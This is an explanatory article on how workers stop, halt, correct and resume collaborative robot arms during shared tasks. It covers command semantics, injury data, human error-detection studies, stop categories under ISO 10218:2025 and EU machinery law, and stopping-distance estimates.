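# Interrupting, resuming and correcting a collaborative robot during shared work

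## Shared work with a robot, and the commands that interrupt it

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot, usually an arm, that shares its workspace with a person. Most industrial robots work behind a fence, and anyone who needs to reach the workpiece has to stop the machine first. A cobot has no fence, so the person can take a part from the gripper, bolt something down while the arm holds it, or reach across the bench while the arm fetches the next piece. Eventually the arm will do something the person did not want. The person then has to intervene, which means changing what the robot does while it is moving or holding a part.

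The name "cobot" dates from 1996, when Northwestern University professors J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin invented a machine for moving loads together with a worker. The first cobots could not move on their own. The worker pushed and the computer only steered, so the worker could stop the machine by ceasing to push. Present-day arms move under their own power, so engineers have to design ways for workers to intervene.

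"Collaborative robot" is a trade term that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) leaves out of its safety standards for robots (ISO 10218-1; ISO, 2025) and robot applications (ISO 10218-2; ISO, 2025). Under both standards, only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpieces and the program as well as the arm. An arm that is probably harmless to the person beside it when sorting foam chips can injure that person when its gripper holds a blade. "Cobot" is still a convenient word, but calling a robot one does not mean it is safe in every application.

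Nelson Shea (2025), who has chaired the ISO group responsible for the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a finished robot cell must protect people but does not need guards or cages. Scanners, light curtains and safety functions inside the robot can also provide protection. She says the 2025 edition of part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with "just a few" in the 2011 edition.

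### What people and arms do together

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, classifies shared work by how closely the worker's and robot's movements are linked. In the loosest arrangement, they work side by side without a fence, each in a separate workspace. In sequential collaboration, they share a workspace and handle the same part one after the other. In cooperation, both move while working on the same part at the same time. In responsive collaboration, the robot adjusts to the worker's movements in real time. Most factory installations use the looser arrangements.

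The shared jobs are often simple. In a hand-over, the arm passes a tool or a part to the person, or takes one back. In kitting, it collects the parts for one job into a box. *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands* (Angleraud, Mehman Sefat and colleagues, 2021) uses both in work on a diesel engine, with an arm that handles bolts and tools. In joint assembly, the arm may hold a piece in position while the person fastens it, or hold a tool between uses. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot with an arm that holds a screwdriver for a person during an assembly and then returns it.

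Interrupting the robot poses a different problem in each of these jobs. If the arm freezes halfway through a hand-over, the person may be left pulling on a part that the gripper still holds. A kitting robot works alone for minutes at a time, so a wrong part can go unnoticed until somebody checks the box. In joint assembly, the person's hands are close to a piece that only the gripper supports, so a "stop" command that opened the gripper would drop the piece on their hands.

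### From task to motor

Take a pump that a worker and an arm assemble together in four steps:

1. The arm fetches a bracket.
2. The arm holds the bracket against the pump housing while the worker bolts it on.
3. The arm fetches the cover.
4. The arm places the cover.

The robot's software usually treats this job at several levels of detail. The top level is the task, which is the whole assembly, with its order of steps and division of labour. At this level the software keeps the task state, a record of which steps are done, which are pending, and where the objects are. The next level is the single step, such as "fetch the bracket", which requires the gripper to be empty and the bracket to be within reach. Each step breaks down into motions. To fetch the bracket, the arm moves above the tray, descends, closes the gripper, lifts the bracket and carries it. The lowest level is motor control,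 a fast loop that has no representation of objects such as the bracket or the pump. It compares the position of each joint with the planned one and adjusts the motor to correct any difference.

Engineers draw the boundaries between task planning and motion control in different places. ISO's draft robotics vocabulary (2025) defines task planning as generating "a task procedure which includes subtasks and motions". *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration*, a review by Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), puts task planning and role allocation at the top level. An intermediate "control abstraction layer" then turns each assigned task into targets for the motion controller, and a low-level controller carries them out.

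Robots that run on large learned models can have the same structure. In the robot that Pashangpour and colleagues built, GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that takes in both images and text, turns the person's spoken request into a sequence of actions such as "approach", "present" and "wait". A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot motions, then produces the movements for each action.

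The layers matter for intervention because a fault occurs at a particular level, and a command helps only if it takes effect there. If the arm picks up the wrong bracket, its motors can be tracking the planned path correctly and its grasp can be firm. The fault is one level up, in the target of the step, so braking the joints will not correct it. If the arm has the right bracket but the worker's hand is in the way, the plan is sound, but the arm has to stop at once, without waiting for a planner to replan the job.

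Motor control can react faster than the planner but lacks the planner's information about the job. When a new instruction arrives, the planner in the system of Pashangpour and colleagues computes a new sequence of actions, which replaces the actions that remain in the old one. This determines what the robot will do next, but a designer still needs a separate way to stop a motion already under way.

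### The commands, by what they leave behind

Five commands cover most of what a person needs to tell a robot arm during a task. With a stop command, the person tells the robot to cease its current motion or task, without specifying whether the task will resume. A halt is a pause in which the robot stands still but keeps its task, its progress and whatever it is holding. A continue command resumes a halted task from a known point. A confirmation is the person's approval, before the robot acts, of what it has understood or is about to do. A correction replaces part of the current task or motion and leaves the rest unchanged. It can be an instruction or a physical push on the arm.

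Two other commands, cancel and undo, often accompany these. Cancel ends the task and drops the remaining steps. Undo reverses the effect of a step the robot has already carried out. Pashangpour and colleagues review earlier projects that implemented these commands. One let people cancel a mobile robot's active task by speech, and another generated undo steps when a corrected instruction required them.

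Three questions separate the seven commands: whether motion ceases, whether the task state survives, and what may happen next.

| Command | Does motion cease? | Is the task state kept? | What may happen next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | The command leaves this open | A person decides whether to resume, change or abandon the task |
| Halt | Yes | Yes, along with the grip on any part | Continue, correct or cancel |
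| Continue | No, it starts again | Yes, the robot works from it | The interrupted motion or the next pending step |
| Confirm | No, the robot is already waiting | Yes | The approved action begins |
| Correct | Sometimes | Yes, except for the part that changes | The amended step or motion, then the rest of the task |
| Cancel | Yes, perhaps after the arm has put down its load | No, the pending steps lapse | A new task |
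| Undo | No, reversing a step takes motion | Yes, set back by one step | The same step again, or a different one |

The entry for corrections is "sometimes" because not every correction requires the arm to stop. The arm may not need to stop when a worker nudges it a few centimetres to the left, but it usually does when the worker wants a different bracket, because it has to put one part down before picking up another.

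Of these commands, "stop" is the one people are most likely to shout, but it gives the least information about what should happen next. A designer can treat it as a halt, which keeps every option open, or as a cancel, which clears the job. The arm stands still in both cases, so a bystander can't tell which has happened until somebody tries to continue.

None of this vocabulary is standard. The draft that ISO circulated in December 2025 defines a protective stop, but its index has no entry for halt, continue, confirm, correct, cancel or undo. Researchers also use the words loosely. Angleraud and colleagues write of "halting the robot and the action plan" where the work must then start afresh, which is nearly the opposite of a halt as defined above. "Interruption" is even vaguer and can mean anything from a question about the robot's progress to a complete change of task. Two robots with identically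 labelled buttons may therefore behave differently, and a buyer has to find out what each robot keeps after a button is pressed.

### Safety functions and task commands

A robot arm may be standing still because a safety function stopped it to protect a person from injury, or because someone who wanted the work done differently stopped it with a task command.

A safety function monitors a condition and brings the machine to a safe state when that condition occurs. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, to avert danger, and the stop needs a deliberate reset afterwards. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for instance when a scanner detects a leg inside a marked zone. These functions must be safety-rated, meaning that engineers have designed and assessed them to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below a stated limit. ISO notes that they can sit in the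 robot, in a separate protective device, or in both. Within the robot, Lagomarsino and colleagues assign harm prevention to the low-level controller, where it does not depend on the plan being right.

A task command directs the work. "Continue", "the other bracket" and "put it back" all refer to the pump, and only software that holds a task state can interpret them. A good way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask what happens when the signal is lost. If the robot misses a "continue", the worker loses a few seconds repeating it, but if a scanner misses a leg, the arm may strike the person.

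By this test a spoken "stop" would need to be a safety function whenever somebody is in danger, but in most systems it is a task command. A microphone has to pick up the word over the noise of the workshop, speech recognition software has to turn it into text, and other software has to match the text to a command and send it to the layer that manages steps. Each link can fail, and ordinary speech software has no stated limit on how often it does. The system of Angleraud and colleagues, which was built for ordering actions and not for emergencies, accepts a phrase only if it contains one action and one target, so it would not accept "stop" alone. A request that arrives while the arm is busy also waits until the arm is free. Designers can and should give "stop" a faster route, but that route would still lack the assessed failure limit that makes a function safety-rated.

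The two kinds also differ in what they preserve. ISO's draft vocabulary specifies that a protective stop "retains the program logic to facilitate a restart", so an arm that halts because someone stepped too close can usually resume where it stopped. But program logic includes less than the state of the task. It can preserve the line the program had reached without any record that the person has since moved the bracket, or that it was the wrong bracket to begin with.

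### The wrong bracket

Suppose that the parts tray holds a short bracket and a long one, and that this pump needs the short one. The arm has closed its gripper on the long bracket and is carrying it towards the housing. The first step is in progress and the other three are pending. The task state lists a bracket in the gripper, with nothing to mark it as wrong. At that moment the commands would have these effects:

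- Stop: the arm ceases to move with the long bracket in its gripper. Whether the pump job is still open depends on how the designer built the command.
- Halt: the arm stands still, keeps hold of the long bracket, and keeps the job open at the first step.
- Continue: after a halt, the arm carries the long bracket on to the housing. The pause has given the worker time, but the mistake is still in the task state.
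- Confirm: a request for approval before the grasp would have let the worker refuse. If the request comes now, before the arm holds the bracket in place for bolting, a hasty "yes" approves the wrong part.
- Correct: the worker says "the short one". The first step gets a new target, the arm swaps the brackets, and the other three steps stand.
- Cancel: all four steps lapse. The arm still has a bracket in its gripper, and the designer must have provided for what becomes of it.
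- Undo: the arm returns the long bracket to the tray and the first step is pending again. Unless the worker also corrects the target, the arm may well pick up the same bracket a second time.

Most workers here would want to halt the robot, correct it, and then have it continue. If the worker's fingers were between the bracket and the housing, the emergency stop would be the right choice, because it is the only manual control in the example that has been assessed for protecting a hand. But the stop would not correct the task state, which after the reset would still list the long bracket as the part to fit.

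## Why a person has to step in, and whether they notice in time

The worker can easily spot the long bracket in the pump example because it is visible in the gripper. Other failures are harder to see, and some are invisible until the arm moves. This matters to a designer because a robot that detects its own mistake can stop and ask for help, but if only the worker can see the mistake, the robot will carry on unless the worker intervenes.

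### Three kinds of failure

In a communication failure, the robot acts on an instruction that the person did not mean to give. The speech recognition software may get the words wrong, or the words may be ambiguous, as "the bracket" is when the tray holds two brackets. People also cause these failures by saying "long" when they mean "short", or by changing their mind after the arm has started moving.

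In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) staged failures of this kind. Participants told a "trainee robot" which basket to put each garment in. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot and made mistakes on purpose, sometimes pretending to misunderstand an instruction and doing something else. When the actor threw a garment at one participant, the participant laughed and explained, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket."

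In an action failure, the robot has the right instruction but carries it out badly. It takes the wrong object, loses its grip, or finds no clear path to the target. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) programmed a real arm to fail in this way at putting coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. In half of its planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes altogether.

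A communication failure and an action failure can look identical to someone watching. When the actor in the laundry study dropped a garment in the wrong basket, some participants blamed their own wording. One repeated the instruction more loudly, adding which right-hand basket they meant and which they did not. Clearer wording helps if the robot misheard, but not if its gripper opened too early.

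A failure of shared understanding occurs when the robot's task state differs from what the person believes about whose turn it is or what is finished. Some of the worst recorded accidents fit this description. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them to death. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when an injection moulding machine automatically started its next cycle. Both workers seem to have treated the machine as out of service while it was still powered and ready to run.

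The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in the pump assembly. Suppose the worker has fastened two of the three bolts and turns away to look for the last one. If the robot's software registers the pause as the end of the step, the arm lets go of a bracket that is only partly attached.

### What the robot can detect for itself

A robot can detect a failure when it has an expected value to compare with a measurement. If the gripper closes further than the width of the bracket, the bracket has probably slipped out. The comparison doesn't help when the expectation is wrong, as when the arm is targeting the long bracket by mistake.

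| Failure | Can the robot detect it? | What does the person see? |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot make out the words | Usually, because the recognition score is low | No response, or a request to repeat |
| Software mishears one valid command as another | Rarely | The wrong action, once it starts |
| The words fit two objects | Yes, if the camera finds both | Nothing, until the arm picks one |
| The person misspeaks or changes their mind | No | The person may realise at once, or only when the arm moves |
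| The arm takes the wrong object | Only if it checks the object against a correct description | The wrong object in the gripper |
| The gripper loses its hold | Usually, from finger position or force | A falling or slipping part |
| The planner finds no path | Yes | An arm that stands still for no obvious reason |
| Robot and person disagree about whose turn it is, or what is finished | Rarely, because its own record looks consistent | Often nothing, until the arm moves |

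The person can more easily notice a failure that depends on what they intended, since the robot has only their words or gestures to go on. Failures inside the robot's software are easier for the robot to detect, because a worker who sees an arm standing still cannot tell whether the robot has failed to find a path, is still calculating, or is waiting for them.

Mismatches over whose turn it is are the hardest to catch, because nothing seems wrong to the person and the robot detects no fault. A scanner can detect that a person is near the arm, but not that the person thinks the arm has finished. A robot without such sensors may not even detect a collision. In 1979, in the first robot-related death in the United States, an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and then kept working. According to Layne, 30 minutes passed before anyone found the worker.

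### Injuries with fenced robots

Most of the injury data comes from conventional industrial robots, which normally work in a cage. Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 and found 41. Most appeared to involve conventional industrial robots, and 34 involved robots fixed in place. In at least 32 cases, the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power.

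Many of these people were repairing or clearing the robot, not sharing a task with it. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 deaths. Where the records include details of the work, it was mostly unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A fence gives little protection to someone who has gone inside to clear a jam. Layne thinks the true number of deaths is higher, because the search relied on words such as "robot" appearing in short descriptions of each incident.

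Non-fatal injuries are more common. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

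The finger injuries are also relevant to cobots, since a worker who holds parts for an arm puts their fingers near its gripper. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that pinching and pinning are among the most frequent causes of injury by fixed robots in the US reports. A stop command given once a pinch hurts can limit the damage, but it may also leave the finger trapped.

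### The missing figures for cobots

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of injury records, with 1,076 claims for robot-related injuries. Reviewers classed 815 of them, about three-quarters, as "collaborative", but the records may be weaker evidence about cobots than they first appear.

That label describes the kind of work and does not show that the robot was a cobot. It covers assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, and welders and related trades filed more of the claims than any other occupation. Only 336 claims describe a robot without a cage, while 150 describe a caged robot and the remaining 590 do not mention whether there was a cage. Annual claims also fell by about half over the two decades, so many date from before the first safety standards for collaborative applications,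 which Suresh and colleagues place in 2012 and 2016. The three-quarters figure therefore does not show what share of injuries cobots cause.

The Ohio claims do indicate how serious robot injuries tend to be. About 85% involved medical care only, with no more than seven days off work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs. Contact with objects or equipment led to 623 claims, overexertion (for example, from lifting parts while loading a robot) to 222, and falls, slips and trips to 114.

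Better statistics would first need a way to identify cobots in the records. *Work health and safety risks and harms of cobots*, a report from the NSW Centre for Work Health and Safety in Australia, lists the unclear boundary between cobots and industrial robots among the barriers to using cobots safely. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) told Claims Journal (2019) that there were no standard codes for robot-related injuries, which made it hard to tell how often they happened.

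An injury rate also requires a count of the people exposed. The encyclopedia of EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry said they used cobots at work. That suggests a large exposed group, but the survey figure cannot be combined with injury counts from Ohio. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates even for Ohio, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms.

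### How many injuries a command could have prevented

None of these sources gives the number of injuries that a timely command would have prevented. The Ohio data provides only a rough upper limit. In 202 of the 1,076 claims, the robot had no power, so a stop command could not have helped. The limit is therefore the remaining 874 claims, of which 522 involved a powered robot and 352 have unknown power status. The real limit must be lower, because some of the injuries near powered robots were back strains or falls that a command would not have prevented, but the published figures do not break down the powered cases by type of injury.

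For a command to work, the person also has to see the danger coming, have time to act, and have a means of acting within reach. One of the Ohio claims illustrates the last point. An employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. Most descriptions in the claims are only one to three sentences long, which is rarely enough to judge what the person could have done.

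For many of the fatal accidents, a task command would have been the wrong tool anyway. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and "lockout", in which the worker isolates the machine from its power supply and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. A stop command may leave the machine ready to restart.

These records leave out successful interventions, because a worker who shouts "stop" in time has no injury to claim for. Even perfect injury statistics would therefore be of little use for estimating how often people catch a robot's errors, so researchers have to study this by watching people work with robots.

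### Whether people catch the errors

Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment at Yale. They were interested in robots that learn from corrections, where a person pushes the arm onto a better path and the robot treats the push as a lesson. Methods for training robots this way rest on three assumptions about people:

- They correct the robot only when it departs significantly from the goal of the task.
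- They can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary.
- They trade precision against physical effort when they make one.

In the experiment, 60 participants from the university community each watched a robot arm carry out 64 pick-and-place tasks and could push it towards the right hole at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn extra pay, but the arm followed fixed paths and everybody received the maximum.

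The researchers varied the robot's competency and the legibility of its motion. Without help, a highly competent robot would succeed in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. The arm's motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated to let an observer guess the goal early) or illegible (starting towards goals the arm did not plan to visit). Ten people took part in each of the six combinations.

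In Wang and colleagues' study, participants failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's errors but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and so miss more of its errors. Participants also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's motions that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The average participant let about five of the incompetent robot's 48 errors pass, or interrupted the competent robot about five times when it was doing nothing wrong.

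The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Participants might also have grown tired, since the incompetent robot made three times as many errors and each correction took a physical push. However, they missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation.

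Timing followed the same pattern. With predictable or legible motion, people corrected the competent robot when about 14% to 16% of its path remained, and the incompetent robot when 4% to 5% remained. If the arm moved at a steady speed, that left more than two seconds of motion with the competent robot and about 0.7 seconds with the incompetent one. People who pushed late may still have noticed the error early and waited, because the arm is easier to steer when it is already close to the holes.

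These results undercut the first two assumptions. To test the first, Wang and colleagues estimated which goals the arm's path supported at each moment and measured how far that estimate was from the correct goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. When the arm moved predictably, people stepped in at an average divergence of 0.0051 for the competent robot and 0.0078 for the incompetent one. The threshold for a correction therefore depends on the robot's record as well as its current error. The missed and unnecessary corrections contradict the second assumption, that people can tell when they need to step in.

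The results barely support the third assumption. More effort went with more precise corrections, but the correlation was weak, and it was weaker for an incompetent robot with legible motion than for one with predictable motion. Legibility made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether the robot would succeed, but with ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

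Wang and colleagues advise against treating the absence of a correction as approval when the robot is highly competent. They report that 7.1% of uncorrected motions were failures with the competent robot and 4.1% with the incompetent one, but these percentages do not fit their other results. The miss rates above imply that about five of the incompetent robot's roughly 21 uncorrected motions were failures, or about a quarter, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. The miss rates are probably the better guide because they are consistent with the total number of corrections in the study. If they are right, the absence of a correction is least reliable as a sign of approval when the robot is performing badly.

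Workers in a workshop may miss more errors than these participants did. The participants had nothing to do except watch the arm, while a worker who is tightening a bolt has less attention to spare. The participants also expected to be paid for catching errors and knew what a correct placement looked like.

### How people respond to an error

The laundry study has no comparable miss rates, but it shows more of what people do after a robot makes a mistake. Its 42 participants each gave instructions for twelve garments and four baskets. The actor made no deliberate errors with 16 of them, but made errors on six of the twelve garments with the other 26. The actor then helped half of this second group correct the errors and left the other half to recover the garment themselves.

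Participants usually corrected the actor by repeating or clarifying the instruction, often more loudly. Some tried to explain the mistake, as one might with a new colleague. Others apologised or wondered whether they had given the wrong instruction. The word "sorry" occurred 31 times with errors and 15 times without. One participant gave up on the robot and took over, saying, "I tell you what I'll pick it up for you!"

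A few people intervened before the error was complete. One said "No, not that one" when they noticed the actor was about to drop a garment into the wrong basket. A human helper would understand this, but a robot that listens only for fixed command words might not. The system of Angleraud and colleagues needs an action and a target in each phrase, so it could not act on this one.

Barnard and colleagues hope that a cobot could use people's spontaneous reactions, such as laughter, an "oh" or a pointing finger, to recognise that its human co-worker has noticed an error. Their findings suggest that this would work unevenly, because some participants showed no visible reaction and calmly repeated the instruction. Reactions also tended to fade. One person laughed, smiled and leaned towards the actor at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". A detector tuned to strong reactions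 would therefore get worse during a shift as the worker got used to the robot's mistakes.

Findings from the laundry task apply only partly to factory work. The "robot" was a person, which probably encouraged politeness and explanation, and putting a shirt in the wrong basket was harmless. Most of the errors became obvious only when the garment landed, and the participant could always take it out, whereas a worker whose hand is next to a descending bracket has to act earlier.

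### How fast a person can react

Neither study measured how long people took to respond after a robot went wrong. Wang and colleagues recorded corrections about 13.5 to 15 seconds after the arm started moving with predictable or legible motion, but for most of that time the arm was travelling normally towards the holes.

General figures for human reaction time give a lower bound on how long a person takes to step in. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites averages of 250 milliseconds for something a person sees, 170 for something they hear and 150 for something they feel. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, which is more than the gap between a worker's fingers and the part in many assembly jobs. The person still has to speak, push or reach for a button, and the robot then has to process the command and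 brake.

These averages also apply only when there is a clear signal, such as a light coming on, and a robot's error may not provide one. An arm carrying the long bracket moves exactly like an arm carrying the short one, so the worker first has to recognise that something is wrong. That may take much longer than the reflex, and workers never notice some errors.

Reaction time also varies over a working day. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* points out that the ISO standards for collaborative applications treat the operator's abilities as fixed and leave out the slower reactions and less precise movements that come with fatigue. A stopping distance calculated for an alert operator may be too short at the end of a night shift.

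Overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, could add a further delay because people may stop watching. The Yale participants showed no sign of this and watched the better robot more critically than the worse one. But even the better robot failed in a quarter of its trials, and the session covered only 64 trials. A factory arm may work for weeks without an error, and the experiment cannot show how closely someone would still be watching by then.

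In the Yale study, an experimenter also sat behind a curtain, watching the session by webcam with an emergency stop within reach. Many cobot users have no such backup. According to EU-OSHA, survey data links cobot use with a higher prevalence of working alone, and when someone working alone misses an error, nobody else is there to catch it.

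## Stopping the robot with safety devices and spoken commands

A worker who notices an error in time can stop the arm by pressing a button or calling out, or a sensor may detect the danger and stop it automatically. In every case, the arm travels some distance before it comes to rest, and its motors may then be on or off. Both the distance and the state of the motors affect whether the stop protects the worker.

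### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power:

- In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power to the motors at once. Brakes bring the arm to rest, and the software no longer controls its path.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control, and the controller cuts the power once the arm is still.
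- In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm in the same way but keep their power and hold it in position.

Engineers may use category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop but not category 2, because the power must be off when the stop is complete. A category 0 stop cuts the power sooner than category 1, but the arm may travel further because the motors cannot help brake it.

Manufacturers make different choices within these rules. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists category 1 for the emergency stop, category 2 for the stop that a scanner or light curtain triggers, and category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* offers a choice of category 0 or 1 for both emergency and protective stops. When someone steps into a scanner's zone, a Universal Robots arm may therefore stay powered while an ABB arm shuts down. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*,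 the arm also keeps to its planned path during a category 2 stop, which should make the motion easier to resume.

### When cutting the power causes harm

Suppose the arm in the pump example is holding the bracket against the housing when the worker presses the emergency stop. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* specifies that this cuts power to both the arm and the tool connection. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, it will drop the bracket, possibly onto the worker's hands. A gripper that stays closed without power will hold on to the bracket, but also to a trapped finger.

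The arm's safety system does not solve this problem because, according to Universal Robots, it does not monitor the gripper. The company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns users to connect grippers so that a power interruption creates no hazard. Whoever builds the finished application has to choose a gripper that fails in the less harmful way.

Cutting the power can also prolong an injury. If the arm has pinned a worker's hand against the housing, its brakes lock when the power goes off, and the hand stays trapped until someone moves the arm. Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), therefore covers moving a robot without drive power, both in the robot's design and in its instruction handbook. A trapped worker who is alone may still be unable to move the arm. An arm that keeps its power could back away by itself, but only if the designer has programmed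 a retreat and the way back is clear.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, so engineers should define an approved way to end each action. In the pump job, a spoken "stop" should leave the arm and gripper powered so the bracket stays where it is. The emergency stop is for when the moving arm is more dangerous than a falling bracket.

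The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as those at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that this function should stop the robot without unintentionally releasing the load and give people less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

### Safety functions in the 2025 standard

Other safety functions can slow or stop the arm automatically. The table compares the main ones with the emergency stop.

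| Function | What triggers it | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Stops and loses power |
| Protective stop | A scanner, a light curtain or a sensor in the robot | Stops, with power on or off depending on the design |
| Monitored standstill | The arm has stopped so that someone can enter its workspace | Stays still with power on, and shuts down if it moves |
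| Speed and separation monitoring | Sensors detect a person coming closer | Slows down, and stops before the person is within reach |
| Power and force limiting | Active throughout the motion | Keeps the force of any contact within limits, and stops if it exceeds them |

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent contact, whereas power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it from causing injury. Part 2 of the standard sets separate limits for a body part that the arm clamps in place and one that it only pushes aside. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for contact over a large area. An arm that applies little force can therefore still exceed the pressure limit if it is carrying a bracket with a sharp corner.

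Performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), set the failure limit for a safety-rated function. IBF Solutions gives level d as the default for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop. The difference makes sense if the emergency stop is a back-up. ABB's manual describes it as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards, and Universal Robots rules it out as a safeguard because someone has to press it.

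Designers can depart from the default levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the list of defaults informative, but ISO marks its annexes on safety functions as normative, or binding. For very weak robots (Class I in the standard), level b is usually enough.

### What happened to ISO/TS 15066

Many of the rules for shared workspaces come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016. According to ISO's introduction, most of its requirements went into part 2 of the new standard. IBF Solutions also places much of the content there, while Universal Robots places it in part 1. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

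"Safety-rated monitored stop" is now called "monitored standstill", and "hand guiding", in which a worker moves the arm by hand, is now "hand-guided control". The older documents listed both as types of collaborative operation, along with speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative operation". It now lists monitored standstill among the general safety functions and keeps the other three as capabilities for collaborative applications.

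According to Universal Robots, a robot must now be in either automatic or manual mode, with no "collaborative" mode between them. In manual mode, the arm moves only while someone holds a switch in its middle position on the handheld control panel. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it harder stops the arm, so a worker who panics will stop it either way.

Another change, which affects anyone adding voice control, is that only one source may command the robot at a time. In the Universal Robots design, external software needs explicit permission to take control. Whoever holds the control panel can always take back control.

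A robot arm sold today may not meet the new requirements. Universal Robots' current models are certified to the 2011 edition, and the company plans to have them certified to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Existing robots can keep working under their original certificates.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies to new machines. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under the directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them is now presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

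The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. Machinery that goes on the market before then must comply with the directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The September listing was under the directive, so manufacturers should check whether the Commission has also listed the standard under the regulation.

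The regulation has separate requirements for a normal stop, an operational stop and an emergency stop. An operational stop leaves the power on, so the machine has to monitor that it stays still. The European edition of ISO's standard (2025) matches the operational stop to the clause on protective stops. The regulation also requires reliable control systems and protection against corruption, including tampering with safety software.

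Extra rules may apply if a stop depends on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which could fall under two EU regulations. The Machinery Regulation sets conformity assessment procedures for certain AI systems, and *Joint industry position* asked the Commission to postpone these by at least 24 months. A 2026 amendment changed the Machinery Regulation to fit better with the EU's AI Act. A company should therefore check the amended text before selling a speech or gesture stop as a safety function.

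### How far the arm travels before it stops

The distance the arm travels between the moment something goes wrong and the moment it stands still is approximately:

d = v(t_notice + t_command + t_recognise) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the arm's speed and a is its deceleration. The three times are how long the person takes to notice the danger, how long they take to give the command, and how long the machine takes to recognise it and start braking. The first part of the distance is what the arm covers at full speed during these times. The second part is the braking distance, which is v²/(2a) because braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2.

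Sources provide some of these times. The visual reaction time of 0.25 seconds given earlier can serve as the time needed to notice, although it is a minimum. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* cites 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a deliberate reach to an emergency stop button. That range presumably includes noticing, and its midpoint of 0.5 seconds is a fair value to use.

The same paper describes a prototype from Nottingham Trent University in which a webcam detects hand gestures and an open palm means "stop". The software classifies about 15 images a second and registers the palm when it appears in two images in a row, which takes about 0.13 seconds. The camera can add another 0.13 seconds and the control loop 0.05, for a total of 0.31 seconds. Other gestures must appear in ten images in a row and can take 0.83 seconds.

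The remaining values are illustrative. Saying "stop" takes 0.4 seconds, software takes 0.5 seconds to recognise the word, and raising a hand takes 0.3 seconds. A button's signal reaches the brakes in 0.05 seconds, and a proximity sensor responds in 0.1 seconds. The arm slows down at 2.5 metres per second squared. If it is moving at 1 m/s, it travels 1 × 1.15 + 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 1.35 metres before a spoken command stops it.

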